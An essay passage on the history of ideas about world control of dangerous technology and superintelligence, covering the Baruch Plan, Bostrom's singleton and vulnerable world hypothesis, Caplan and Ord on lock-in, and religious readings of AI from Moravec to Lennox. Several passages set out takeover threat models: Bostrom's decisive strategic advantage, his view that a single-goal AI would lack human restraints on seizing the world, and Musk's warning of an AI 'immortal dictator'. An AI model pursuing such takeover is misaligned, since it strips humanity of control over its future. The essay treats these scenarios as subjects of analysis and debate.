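The American government proposed something narrower. In March 1946, a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the plan known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, revised it and presented it to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), is full of religious language. He told the delegates that they had come to choose between "the quick and the dead", an old phrase for the living and the dead whom Christ will judge. He spoke of salvation, faith and damnation, and wanted the world to punish those who threaten "the peace and safety". Paul wrote that people would be speaking of peace and safety when sudden disaster struck them, though nothing suggests that Baruch, who was Jewish,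 had the verse in mind.

Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, own and run every plant that made dangerous quantities of bomb material, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and their citizens could still build research reactors or make radioactive tracers under licence. The monopoly was meant to make inspection easier, because any dangerous plant in other hands would be a violation and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The Authority also had to lead the world in atomic research, since otherwise its inspectors might not recognise a new route to a bomb.

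The hardest part was punishment. Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted penalties fixed in advance and no veto for any country that broke the rules, although the UN Charter gave five great powers a veto over enforcement action. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system, which would be introduced in stages, was working. Baruch added the emphasis on punishment. The Acheson–Lilienthal report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

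The Authority would have outranked every state in its one field, but it would not have been a world government. It would have had no say over taxes, borders or ordinary armies, and Baruch wanted it to interfere as little as possible in each country's economy.

Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later. According to an American government summary in the nuclear archive of the advocacy group ICAAD, he proposed a convention that would ban atomic weapons at once and require all stocks to be destroyed within three months of ratification, and he kept the veto. The two sides disagreed about whether controls or the ban should come first. Starting with controls would have made the Soviet Union open its mines and factories while only the Americans had bombs, and starting with the ban would have made the Americans give up their bombs in return for a promise. A parliamentary paper in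 the National Library of New Zealand records that the Soviet delegates also said the Authority would be an American trust, because the United States could always count on a majority of votes.

*Time* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, none of them friendly to Moscow, were also unhappy with American inflexibility. The commission still approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's history calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

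A fairer offer might also have failed. The historian David Holloway examines Stalin's cables in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center. In October 1946 one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers complained that their position looked like opposition to all verification, and Stalin soon agreed to add permanent international inspection to the Soviet proposals. He was willing to compromise on details, but in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, since Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his either. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and find that the American administration had itself lost hope by the middle of 1946.

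The atomic commission ended in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has much weaker powers. Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws the lesson for superintelligent AI that limited and targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. Zaidi and Dafoe note limits to the comparison. Private companies build most AI, far more people can enter the field, inspectors have no obvious equivalent of a uranium mine to watch, and no AI disaster has shown the public the danger as the bomb did in 1945. They also find the episode encouraging in one respect. Influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up, which they take to show that a scheme that would normally look naive can become official policy when people are frightened enough.

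### The singleton

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to turn these worries into an academic subject. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) listed a repressive global totalitarian regime as a danger alongside nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence. The field thus studied world tyranny from early on, and efforts to prevent the other dangers could also lead to it.

In a short note, *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory.

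A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few rules and otherwise left people alone. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, so the concept is wider than world government. A singleton may contain as many competing groups as a liberal democracy. Baruch's Authority would not have been one, because the great powers would still have run everything except atomic energy. The Beast's reign ends after forty-two months, but if a singleton went bad, there might be nobody outside it who could end its rule.

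Bostrom thought a good singleton could solve problems that separate states cannot, above all arms races. It could also stop the first group to get a decisive technology from using it against everyone else. The danger is that "all the eggs are in one basket". If one country adopts a ruinous system today, its rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and foreign technology and examples reach the rest. None of this would happen under a bad singleton. Bostrom wrote that, with good enough surveillance and mind control, it might be stable for ever.

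Nick Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity would eventually form a singleton, partly because people had moved from small bands to chiefdoms, cities, nations and international bodies. The trend is less steady than that list suggests, since empires also break up. Their breakup is partly why the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a faster route to a singleton through AI. If an AI system became good enough at AI research to improve itself or its successors, the outcome would depend on how long it then took to reach superintelligence. If it took days, a project only a few months ahead could finish before its nearest competitor had started, but if it took decades, competitors would have time to copy, buy or steal the methods. A project that got far enough ahead would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic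 advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. It could then stop anyone else from catching up and form a singleton.

Bostrom used the bomb to show why a power able to take over the world might not do so. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States had a nuclear monopoly. It could have threatened the Soviet Union, as Russell suggested, or bargained for a strong world authority. It made a half-hearted attempt at the second and ended up with neither. Bostrom thought that human organisations hold back because they may not value ruling the world much more than being safe, they doubt that the attempt will work, they have moral scruples, and they depend on many people who might refuse to take part. He considered an AI system with a single set of goals more likely than a government to attempt a takeover, because it might have none of these reasons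 to hold back.

The argument depends most on how fast AI improves. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with AI-risk researchers for years, expects improvements to come from many places and spread between developers, so no project would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. If Hanson is right, AI is much less likely to produce a singleton than Bostrom suggested, though several powerful states or companies could still form one by agreement or conquest.

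### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom returned to world governance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and people cannot put a drawn ball back. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck more than wisdom.

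Bostrom's main illustration is a different history of physics, in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would get out, and some people would use it. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew in 1933 that building one would be difficult.

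The hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's term for the present state of the world, which he says has three features. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are involved. People's motives also vary widely. Many act from self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

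"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of the population, the first figure is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza, but far short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thought people might reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent even a disaster of this size.

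He distinguishes four ways for the world to be vulnerable.

| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain strong reasons to use weapons that could devastate civilisation |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people each gain a little from an act that does slight harm |
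| 0 | "Surprising strangelets" | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden danger |

In the strangelets example, a physics experiment turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider this all but impossible, but Bostrom points out that experts can miscalculate. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom places a race to build superintelligence under type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

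Bostrom considers four responses. Stopping all technological progress would be nearly impossible and, in his view, an existential catastrophe. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but this only delays the danger if defence stays harder than attack.

Changing people's motives would also do little to reduce a type 1 threat. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new weapon. The number could be one or many thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of destroyers helps only if the number needed falls between half the old total and the old total. That interval covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10% of a range of three powers of ten and 5% of a range of six.

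This leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom supposes that more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter, which would be nearly eight thousand people in 2019, so the police would have to catch them before they acted. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can ask for an explanation or send the police. The tag's name is deliberately Orwellian. Prophecy writers had long imagined the mark of the Beast as a device that everyone must carry on the body, although Bostrom's tag has nothing to do with worship. He calculates that the system would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1% of world output. This is true if output is adjusted for price differences between countries,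 but at market exchange rates the cost would have been slightly above 1%.

Global governance is the answer to type 2a, because a government with perfect control over its own citizens could still attack. An institution with enough power could forbid all states to use the weapon. Global governance would also be necessary against type 1 if even one state refused to monitor its people. Bostrom accepts that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower could do this as well as a world institution. He doesn't explain how to establish such governance, and the failure of 1946 suggests that this is the hardest part.

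Bostrom argues for acting early because a dangerous discovery could spread in days, while states have needed decades to agree on much smaller problems and still have nuclear weapons despite the fear of the Cold War. A surveillance system would therefore have to exist before anyone knew which threat it was meant to stop. He recognises that a system kept on standby amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", which is dangerous even if nobody intends to activate it. He suggests designs that require the consent of several independent bodies before anyone can see the data, but leaves open whether they would work.

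Bostrom attaches more caveats than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He says that he has left out most of the arguments against surveillance and world governance because people already know them, and he offers no verdict on the overall balance. He would start with narrow measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories. He nevertheless concludes that the hypothesis gives people a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability, which he never estimates. Much of the rest of his argument follows from his definition of a vulnerability as something that the present order almost certainly cannot survive. The main dispute is whether any future technology would create such a vulnerability,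 and the paper offers no direct evidence on this.

### Caplan and Ord on lock-in

The economist Bryan Caplan had already made the opposing case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Caplan asked why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China softened from within after Stalin and Mao died. In a draft he posted on Econlib (2005), he explained this as a dilemma. A regime survives only if each new leader believes in it as firmly as the last. While free countries exist, future leaders see how much better people live elsewhere and lose their faith. If the regime cuts them off from the outside to prevent this, it falls behind its rivals.

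World government would remove the dilemma, because there would be no outside world for people to see and no rival state to fall behind. Caplan therefore named movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that solves the problem of succession as the main technological danger. Life extension is an example, since a dictator who did not die would need no successor.

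In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The chapter lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. Caplan warned that using world government to deal with other catastrophic risks could lead to a worse one, and he thought the history of totalitarianism showed that people underrate moderation and inaction.

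Caplan's figures are guesses, as he acknowledged. His theory rests on a handful of regimes, and North Korea is an awkward case for it. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice without loosening its control much, even though neighboring South Korea is rich and free. But North Korea is also very poor, as Caplan's dilemma predicts. Others thought he was worrying about the wrong thing. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) told a meeting of catastrophic risk researchers that he had wanted a world government since 1978. He saw a libertarian bias among them, and answered that there are risks of government but "also risks of anarchy".

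The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord took a position between these two in *The Precipice* (2020). He worries about both extinction and lock-in, a dystopia that can no longer be changed, and he describes three ways lock-in could happen. A small group could force it on everyone else, competition could drive people into a world that nobody wants, or most people could choose it because of a mistaken ideology. Only the first resembles the reign of the Beast, and the other two do not require a world government.

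Ord also thinks that "world government" means too many different things for a simple yes or no. It can mean stronger international institutions for a few dangerous technologies, or a world that works like one big country. He warns that the second could raise the total risk, through global totalitarianism or by locking in bad values permanently.

### Comparing the two risks

Both sides agree that extinction and permanent tyranny are terrible. They differ on the probabilities, and a simple inequality makes this easier to see. Let *R* be the chance of an existential catastrophe without global control and *r* the chance with it. Let *L* be the chance that global control ends in lock-in, and *S* the share of the future's value that lock-in would destroy. Control is then worth having only if

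*R* − *r* > *L* × *S*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that control cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, a gain of 8 percentage points, and that a locked-in tyranny would destroy half of all future value. If the chance of lock-in is 10%, the expected loss is 5 points (10 × 0.5), so control is worth it. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 10 points, so it is not. The gain and the loss are equal at 16%. Peter Thiel, who argues that the remedy is the worse danger, is in effect claiming that the expected loss from tyranny exceeds the gain from control.

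Nobody knows the real probabilities. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and many people think it is far lower. Caplan's 25% chance of tyranny in a united world would mean an expected loss of about 12 points if tyranny destroyed half of all value, which is more than the 8 points gained in the example. But his estimate covers any tyranny that lasts at least a thousand years, and if humanity could recover afterwards, the share lost might be much smaller than half.

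The formula also leaves out the chance of lock-in without global control. A country or company that won a race to superintelligence might impose a tyranny on the world that a global authority would have prevented. *L* should therefore be only the chance of lock-in that control adds. If the world already has a 5% chance of lock-in and control raises it to 20%, *L* is 15 points, or 7.5 after halving. That is less than 8, so control now comes out ahead in the second example.

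The left-hand side of the formula is also correct only if every catastrophe destroys all future value, but Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of humanity. If civilisation recovered and permanently lost only a tenth of future value, removing 8 points of risk would gain 0.8 points. Even a 2% chance of lock-in would outweigh that gain. An argument for world government that starts from the vulnerable world hypothesis therefore needs a further reason to think that devastation would be permanent.

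People will also disagree about *S* on moral grounds. Someone who believes that a life under perpetual tyranny is still worth living may set it well below half. Someone who expects mass torture may set it above one, which would make lock-in worse than extinction. Others would reject the calculation altogether, because they think constant surveillance of everyone is wrong whatever the expected result.

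The formula also omits the risks of trying to gain control. Baruch's negotiations failed, and Russell's threats might have started the war he wanted to prevent. A fuller calculation would include the chance that the attempt fails and leaves the world more hostile. It would also include the harms of surveillance that people would suffer even if no tyrant took over, such as lost privacy and more cautious speech, and benefits such as less crime and fewer conventional wars.

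Finally, the inequality compares only two options. Inspections of nuclear plants, or checks on who can order dangerous DNA, remove some of the risk and leave nearly two hundred governments in place. If such a measure cut the risk from 10% to 6% and brought a 1% chance of lock-in, the net gain would be 3.5 points. Full control gained only 3 points in the first example, even though it removed twice as much risk.

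## Religious hopes and fears among AI's builders, 1988–2017

Bostrom wrote about superintelligence mainly as a danger, but several people who popularised the idea before him, including working engineers, hoped it would abolish death. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the scholar of religion Robert Geraci argued that their books, a kind of writing he called Apocalyptic AI, share the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The description fits some of these writers much better than others, and it leaves open whether they were right.

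### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who did important early work on robot navigation, predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence within a few decades. He thought people could keep up only by "uploading", or moving their minds into machines. He based the forecast on the exponential growth in computer speed over previous decades, which he assumed would continue. He published it in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978 and expanded it in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

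In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined how uploading might work. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. Once the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer. Moravec thought a person was a pattern rather than a particular body, so a good enough copy of the pattern would be that person. On this view, future machines could resurrect the dead by simulating them accurately. But if the surgeon copied every layer and removed none, there would be two patients, and the one on the operating table would still eventually die. Whether uploading saves anybody therefore depends on a disputed theory of personal identity.

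Moravec expected people who kept their bodies to live pleasantly too, in what he called "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci (2010) compares to the Garden of Eden in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*. Robots would do the work, mostly in space, and everyone would own shares in the robot companies. In *Apocalyptic AI and the Stories Technology Tells with Robert Geraci*, an episode of the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, Geraci recalls that he found the shares harder to believe in than the uploading, because he saw no reason why the inventor of such a robot would give shares away.

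Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines for blind people and for music synthesizers, brought these ideas to far more readers in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He held that evolution and technology both follow a general law of exponential growth. He saw the doubling of transistors on a chip (Moore's law) as one case of this law, and expected another technology to continue the trend when silicon reached its limits. In 1999 he predicted that a thousand-dollar computer would match the raw capacity of a human brain by about 2020, and that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test by conversing like people. In 2005 he predicted that the Singularity, when machine intelligence would far surpass ours and people would merge with it, would come in 2045. He expected intelligence to then spread through space until the universe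 "wakes up".

Kurzweil called his work a spiritual quest, wrote that people would need a new religion, and predicted that machines would one day attend religious services. In the documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009), he said "not yet" when asked whether God exists.

The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer only manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it, so a simulated brain need not be conscious, just as a simulated stomach doesn't digest pizza. Kurzweil replied that single neurons understand nothing either, yet together they make a mind. If Searle is right, an uploaded person might talk and joke as before without experiencing anything. His objection undermines the hope of immortality much more than the forecast of powerful machines, since a machine could outthink people, or kill them, without being conscious.

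### De Garis and the war over godlike machines

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist who tried to build artificial brains in Japan and later in China, expected much the same machines and feared them. He called them "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the atom would lead. He worried that machines improving themselves by experiment might lose whatever sympathy for people their designers had built in. People could not check a change beforehand, because understanding it would take more intelligence than they have. He concluded that no initial moral code would be reliable.

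Like the atomic scientists, he favoured world government. He thought artilects alone were a strong reason to create, within a generation, a "skeleton world government" that could ban them or at least impose a moratorium. He doubted that states would manage this in time, since each army would fear the other side's robot soldiers. He was also unsure that a ban should last for ever, and asked whether preventing the next stage of evolution might be a crime on a cosmic scale.

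*The Artilect War*, a paper de Garis wrote for the first conference on artificial general intelligence in 2008, predicts a war over whether to build artilects. It divides future humanity into Cosmists, who want to build them, Terrans, who want to stop the Cosmists, and Cyborgs, who want to become artilects by adding parts to their own brains. The Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives, and they have to attack before the machines become too clever to defeat. They seize the world government, which de Garis expects by the middle of the century and had recommended in 1990 as a safeguard, and begin a purge. The Cosmists have prepared for this and fight back, and billions of people die in the war.

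He supported the forecast with arithmetic. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal up to ten times a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. If engineers could store one bit on every atom, a hand-held computer might reach 10⁴⁰ bits a second and one the size of an asteroid 10⁵², or 10³⁶ times the brain's rate. De Garis expected one bit per atom by about 2020, but commercial chips are still far from that. He also recognised that speed would not be enough without knowledge of how brains produce intelligence.

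His predicted death toll has weaker support. He drew a rising line through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars and extended it to the late twenty-first century. He chose those three wars because they were large, and the line has nothing to do with AI. He also asked his lecture audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. They usually split somewhere between 60–40 and 40–60, which he took as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be, though electorates often split as evenly without going to war.

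Other technology enthusiasts had doubts about the war de Garis predicted. Finney (1997), in a mailing-list post titled *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, pointed out that Moravec had imagined a calmer outcome, in which the machines move into space and leave the earth alone for some time. The writer Giulio Prisco thought Cosmists would not start a war, because education and civilisation were making people gentler. Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, found Prisco's grand dreams both fascinating and terrifying. De Garis kept building, and in 2008 he was directing a project in China to make an artificial brain from 15,000 neural-network modules.

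### Geraci's thesis

In his 2008 article, Geraci identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. The believer feels alienated in the present world, longs for a heavenly new one, and expects a purified body fit to live there. He found all three in Moravec and Kurzweil. Their alienation comes from having a brain that learns slowly, forgets and dies. Moravec called the waste of knowledge the worst thing about a person's death. Their new world is one of computation, and their new body is mechanical or virtual. Geraci thought they were also as certain about the course of history as the ancient visionaries, though they believed evolution had fixed it rather than God.

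Robert Geraci began by closely comparing popular books on robotics with Revelation, Paul's letters and Jewish apocalypses such as 4 Ezra. For his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he also interviewed roboticists and AI researchers, spent time at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, and did fieldwork in Second Life, an online virtual world where some users hoped to live permanently. Hans Moravec declined to meet him, emailing that he was too busy making the future happen to talk about it.

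Geraci's fieldwork partly limits his thesis. Many people at the Robotics Institute told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before, and he accepted that Western robotics research does not and cannot depend on such promises. In a survey he advertised through robotics websites, 30% of enthusiasts had read at least one book making such claims. That figure is high, but the respondents were visitors to those websites who chose to answer. Apocalyptic ideas were much more common in the popular books and among their readers than in the laboratories.

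He nevertheless thought the promises had helped win money and attention. Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found, opened on a NASA site in California with funding from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Two National Science Foundation officials, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, edited the proceedings of government-sponsored conferences on using technology to enhance people. Bainbridge also helped to found a group devoted to mind uploading. Kurzweil testified to Congress in favour of a nanotechnology bill that became law in December 2003, and Geraci credits advocacy by Kurzweil and others with leading Congress to double its spending on the field.

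The attention is easier to demonstrate than the effect on budgets. Nanotechnology had plenty of ordinary backers, including chemists and chip makers, and Geraci does not show what Congress would have spent without Kurzweil. Lawmakers wrote their worries about superintelligent machines into the bill, so they took the forecast partly as a warning. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main American engineering society, published a special report on the Singularity. Geraci rightly regards the report as evidence that engineers took the idea seriously, but most of the contributors thought the Singularity was very far off or impossible.

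### Where the likeness came from

In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, an extract from his 2022 book, Geraci traces technological salvation to Christian theology. The religious and technological ideas could also resemble each other because they answer the same need. Moravec and Kurzweil certainly knew the Bible's language, and Geraci thinks they used it on purpose, but they may have borrowed only the phrases. Moravec could also draw on the growth of computing power, Darwin and Arthur C. Clarke's science fiction.

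The comparison with Japan is better evidence. Japanese engineers had the same chips and the same growth curves, but Geraci found that the popular books about their robots drew on other religious ideas. Shinto priests blessed industrial robots arriving at factories, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Leaving the body behind was not the goal. This suggests that a culture's religion influences what its engineers hope for. But it is only one comparison, and the desire to escape death is much older than either tradition. Gilgamesh seeks immortality in a Mesopotamian epic that predates every Jewish apocalypse.

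The three elements also leave out differences between the structures. In Revelation, God judges persecutors and vindicates their victims, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil describe no villains to be punished. Christian teaching holds that the body will be raised and transformed, but Moravec wanted to discard his. For this reason, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld has argued that "cybernetic immortality" and Christian resurrection are rival hopes. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, Ali argues that Geraci looks at religion but misses its entanglement with race and colonialism.

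Geraci also uses the word "religion" broadly. He borrows the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman, which would include much of philosophy. In AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he admits that a scholar of religion may see it everywhere, like a worker with a hammer who sees only nails, but he does not think he is far wrong here.

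### The Rapture for nerds

People who mocked the Singularity noticed its likeness to religious belief before scholars did. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) dismisses it as "the Rapture for nerds", and the phrase caught on as "rapture of the nerds". The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier complained in 2010 that books on the Singularity were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops.

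Kurzweil told doubters that they think in straight lines while history moves exponentially. This reply assumes that exponential growth will continue and that more computing power brings more intelligence, which were the points in dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote "Singularitarian Principles" in 2000 and later became a leading voice on AI risk, gave a better general reply in a 2008 essay on whether humanism is a substitute for religion. He wrote that people dreamed of flying by magic potion long before the Wright brothers, and that only the potion was irrational. Wanting to live longer may likewise be reasonable, even if people first looked for eternal life in the wrong place.

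The jibe contains a fair suspicion that people who badly want to be saved will expect salvation in their own lifetimes. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a version of this in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign that forecasters placed it near the end of their own life expectancy. But more than a third of the forecasts, whenever they were made, put it 15 to 25 years away, which was good reason to distrust the dates even without that bias.

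In a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, a British centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, Geraci himself argued that the religious parallels cast doubt on predictions of godlike machines and immortal robot bodies, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. A bad record is a legitimate reason for doubt, just as the many failed identifications of the Antichrist are a reason to doubt new ones. But it counts most against forecasts made by the same method, and Geraci recognised that Moravec and Kurzweil relied on measurable trends rather than visions. His other objections, that exponential growth cannot last and that a program for answering email is a long way from a god, do not depend on the parallels with religion.

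Geraci also thought in 2018 that Moravec's future looked little closer than it had in the 1980s. That now looks wrong for machine intelligence, since computers write software and prove theorems, but it still holds for uploading, which nobody is close to doing with a human brain. Moravec's forecasts of machine intelligence and uploading were equally apocalyptic in Geraci's sense, so nobody in 2018 could have used that label to tell which would do better. Geraci now says he is undecided about superintelligence. In *Future-Proofing Humanity and Building a Global Mind with Robert Geraci*, another episode of the podcast, he treats human extinction, including through AI, as a real possibility to prepare for.

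### Forecasts without salvation

Geraci counted de Garis among the Apocalyptic AI authors, but de Garis's forecast fits the pattern only in part, and a forecast of extinction alone hardly fits it at all.

| | Alienation | Perfect world | New bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient apocalypses | Evil rules and good people suffer | God's kingdom | Glorified bodies |
| Moravec and Kurzweil | Brains are slow and die | A universe of thinking machines | Machine or virtual bodies |
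| De Garis | Human concerns look petty beside the cosmos | Cosmists hope for one, but he expects a war | For Cyborgs only |
| Extinction through AI | Not required | None | None |

De Garis described Cosmism as a "scientist's religion" whose followers would feel that they were building gods. His own attitude, though, was closer to the mixture of fear and fascination that, in the theologian Rudolf Otto's view, people feel when they meet the holy. Geraci explains Otto's view in an interview, TheoFantastique's *Robert Geraci*, and says that science fiction characters react to intelligent machines in the same way. De Garis reported this mixture in himself and in most of his listeners.

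A forecast that AI will kill everyone resembles Revelation only in predicting a coming end, and forecasts of asteroid strikes share that resemblance. Many people who warn of extinction also hope for a glorious future if AI goes well, and Geraci's thesis applies better to that hope. Critics who have since called AI-risk warnings a cult often extend the religious comparison to the warnings, which requires a separate argument.

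### The demon and the church

Some builders used religious terms without prompting from scholars. In October 2014 Elon Musk, who ran the electric carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said. He added that in the stories the man with the pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out. He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulation, perhaps at the international level.

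Musk's remark about the demon made headlines, but it has little to do with the end of the world in Revelation. It is about a magician who overestimates his control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had used a similar image in his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). A golem is a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend. According to Arc's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, Wiener compared the misuse of automation for profit or nuclear war with the sin of sorcery. Despite his warning, Musk helped found the AI company OpenAI in 2015. In 2018 he warned that AI could become "an immortal dictator from which we would never escape". This is closer to the Beast than the demon was, although it contains no religious word, because it describes a harmful singleton.

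Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, founded a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015. *Wired* magazine made it widely known in 2017. Its tax papers named him as "Dean" and gave its purpose as the realisation, acceptance and worship of a godhead based on AI. The church planned to fund research towards that godhead and run workshops. Levandowski told *Wired* that a machine a billion times smarter than the smartest human might as well be called a god, even if it did not make lightning. He wanted people to prepare for a peaceful handover of control, and he hoped the machine would treat humans as its respected elders.

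In *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a speech at a German Catholic convention, Wendland (2022) described the odd bargain in this plan, in which the founders would worship their god, remind it that they had made it, and expect some gratitude in return. The makers of the image in Revelation also worship what they have made, but they have no say in how it behaves.

Way of the Future seems never to have held regular services. Levandowski began to close it in 2020, the year a court sentenced him to prison for stealing trade secrets from Google (Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021). The church gave its remaining money, about $175,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. In November 2023 Levandowski told Bloomberg that he was reviving the church. It is the clearest case of an AI builder founding a religion, but it was one man's project with hardly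 any visible congregation, so it is weak evidence of what other engineers believed.

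## Prophecy teachers find AI in Revelation, 2017–2026

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story about a small team that secretly builds a superhuman AI and uses it to take over the world. John Lennox, an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford who writes in defence of Christianity, replied to such visions in *2084: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (2020). He aimed partly to rebut the hope of living for ever by uploading the mind. He also conjectured that some passages of Revelation might relate to AI.

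### John Lennox's conjecture

Lennox explained his reasoning to the engineer Robert J. Marks in a podcast, excerpted in Mind Matters' *Do Some Passages in the Book of Revelation Seem to Talk About AI?* He starts from a principle he learned from C. S. Lewis, that symbols usually stand for something real. He thinks the Beast stands for a world authority or leader with absolute control over society, and he finds it "rather chilling" that only people with a mark may buy and sell. He compares the mark to an implanted chip, to a compulsory bracelet in one of Tegmark's scenarios, and to China's social credit system. He asks whether the image that receives breath could be a partial form of AGI, and answers, "We just don't know."

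Lennox is much more modest than most writers on the subject, since he names no date, company or candidate. But his principle that a symbol stands for a reality doesn't favour the future over the past, because that reality could be the Roman Empire. The chip also goes beyond the verse. In the King James Bible people receive the mark "in" the right hand, which may have helped readers to imagine an implant, but the Greek preposition means "on", as most modern translators render it. The comparison with China is partly right. China has no single score that decides what each citizen may buy, but its courts keep blacklists of people who ignore judgments, and those people cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets.

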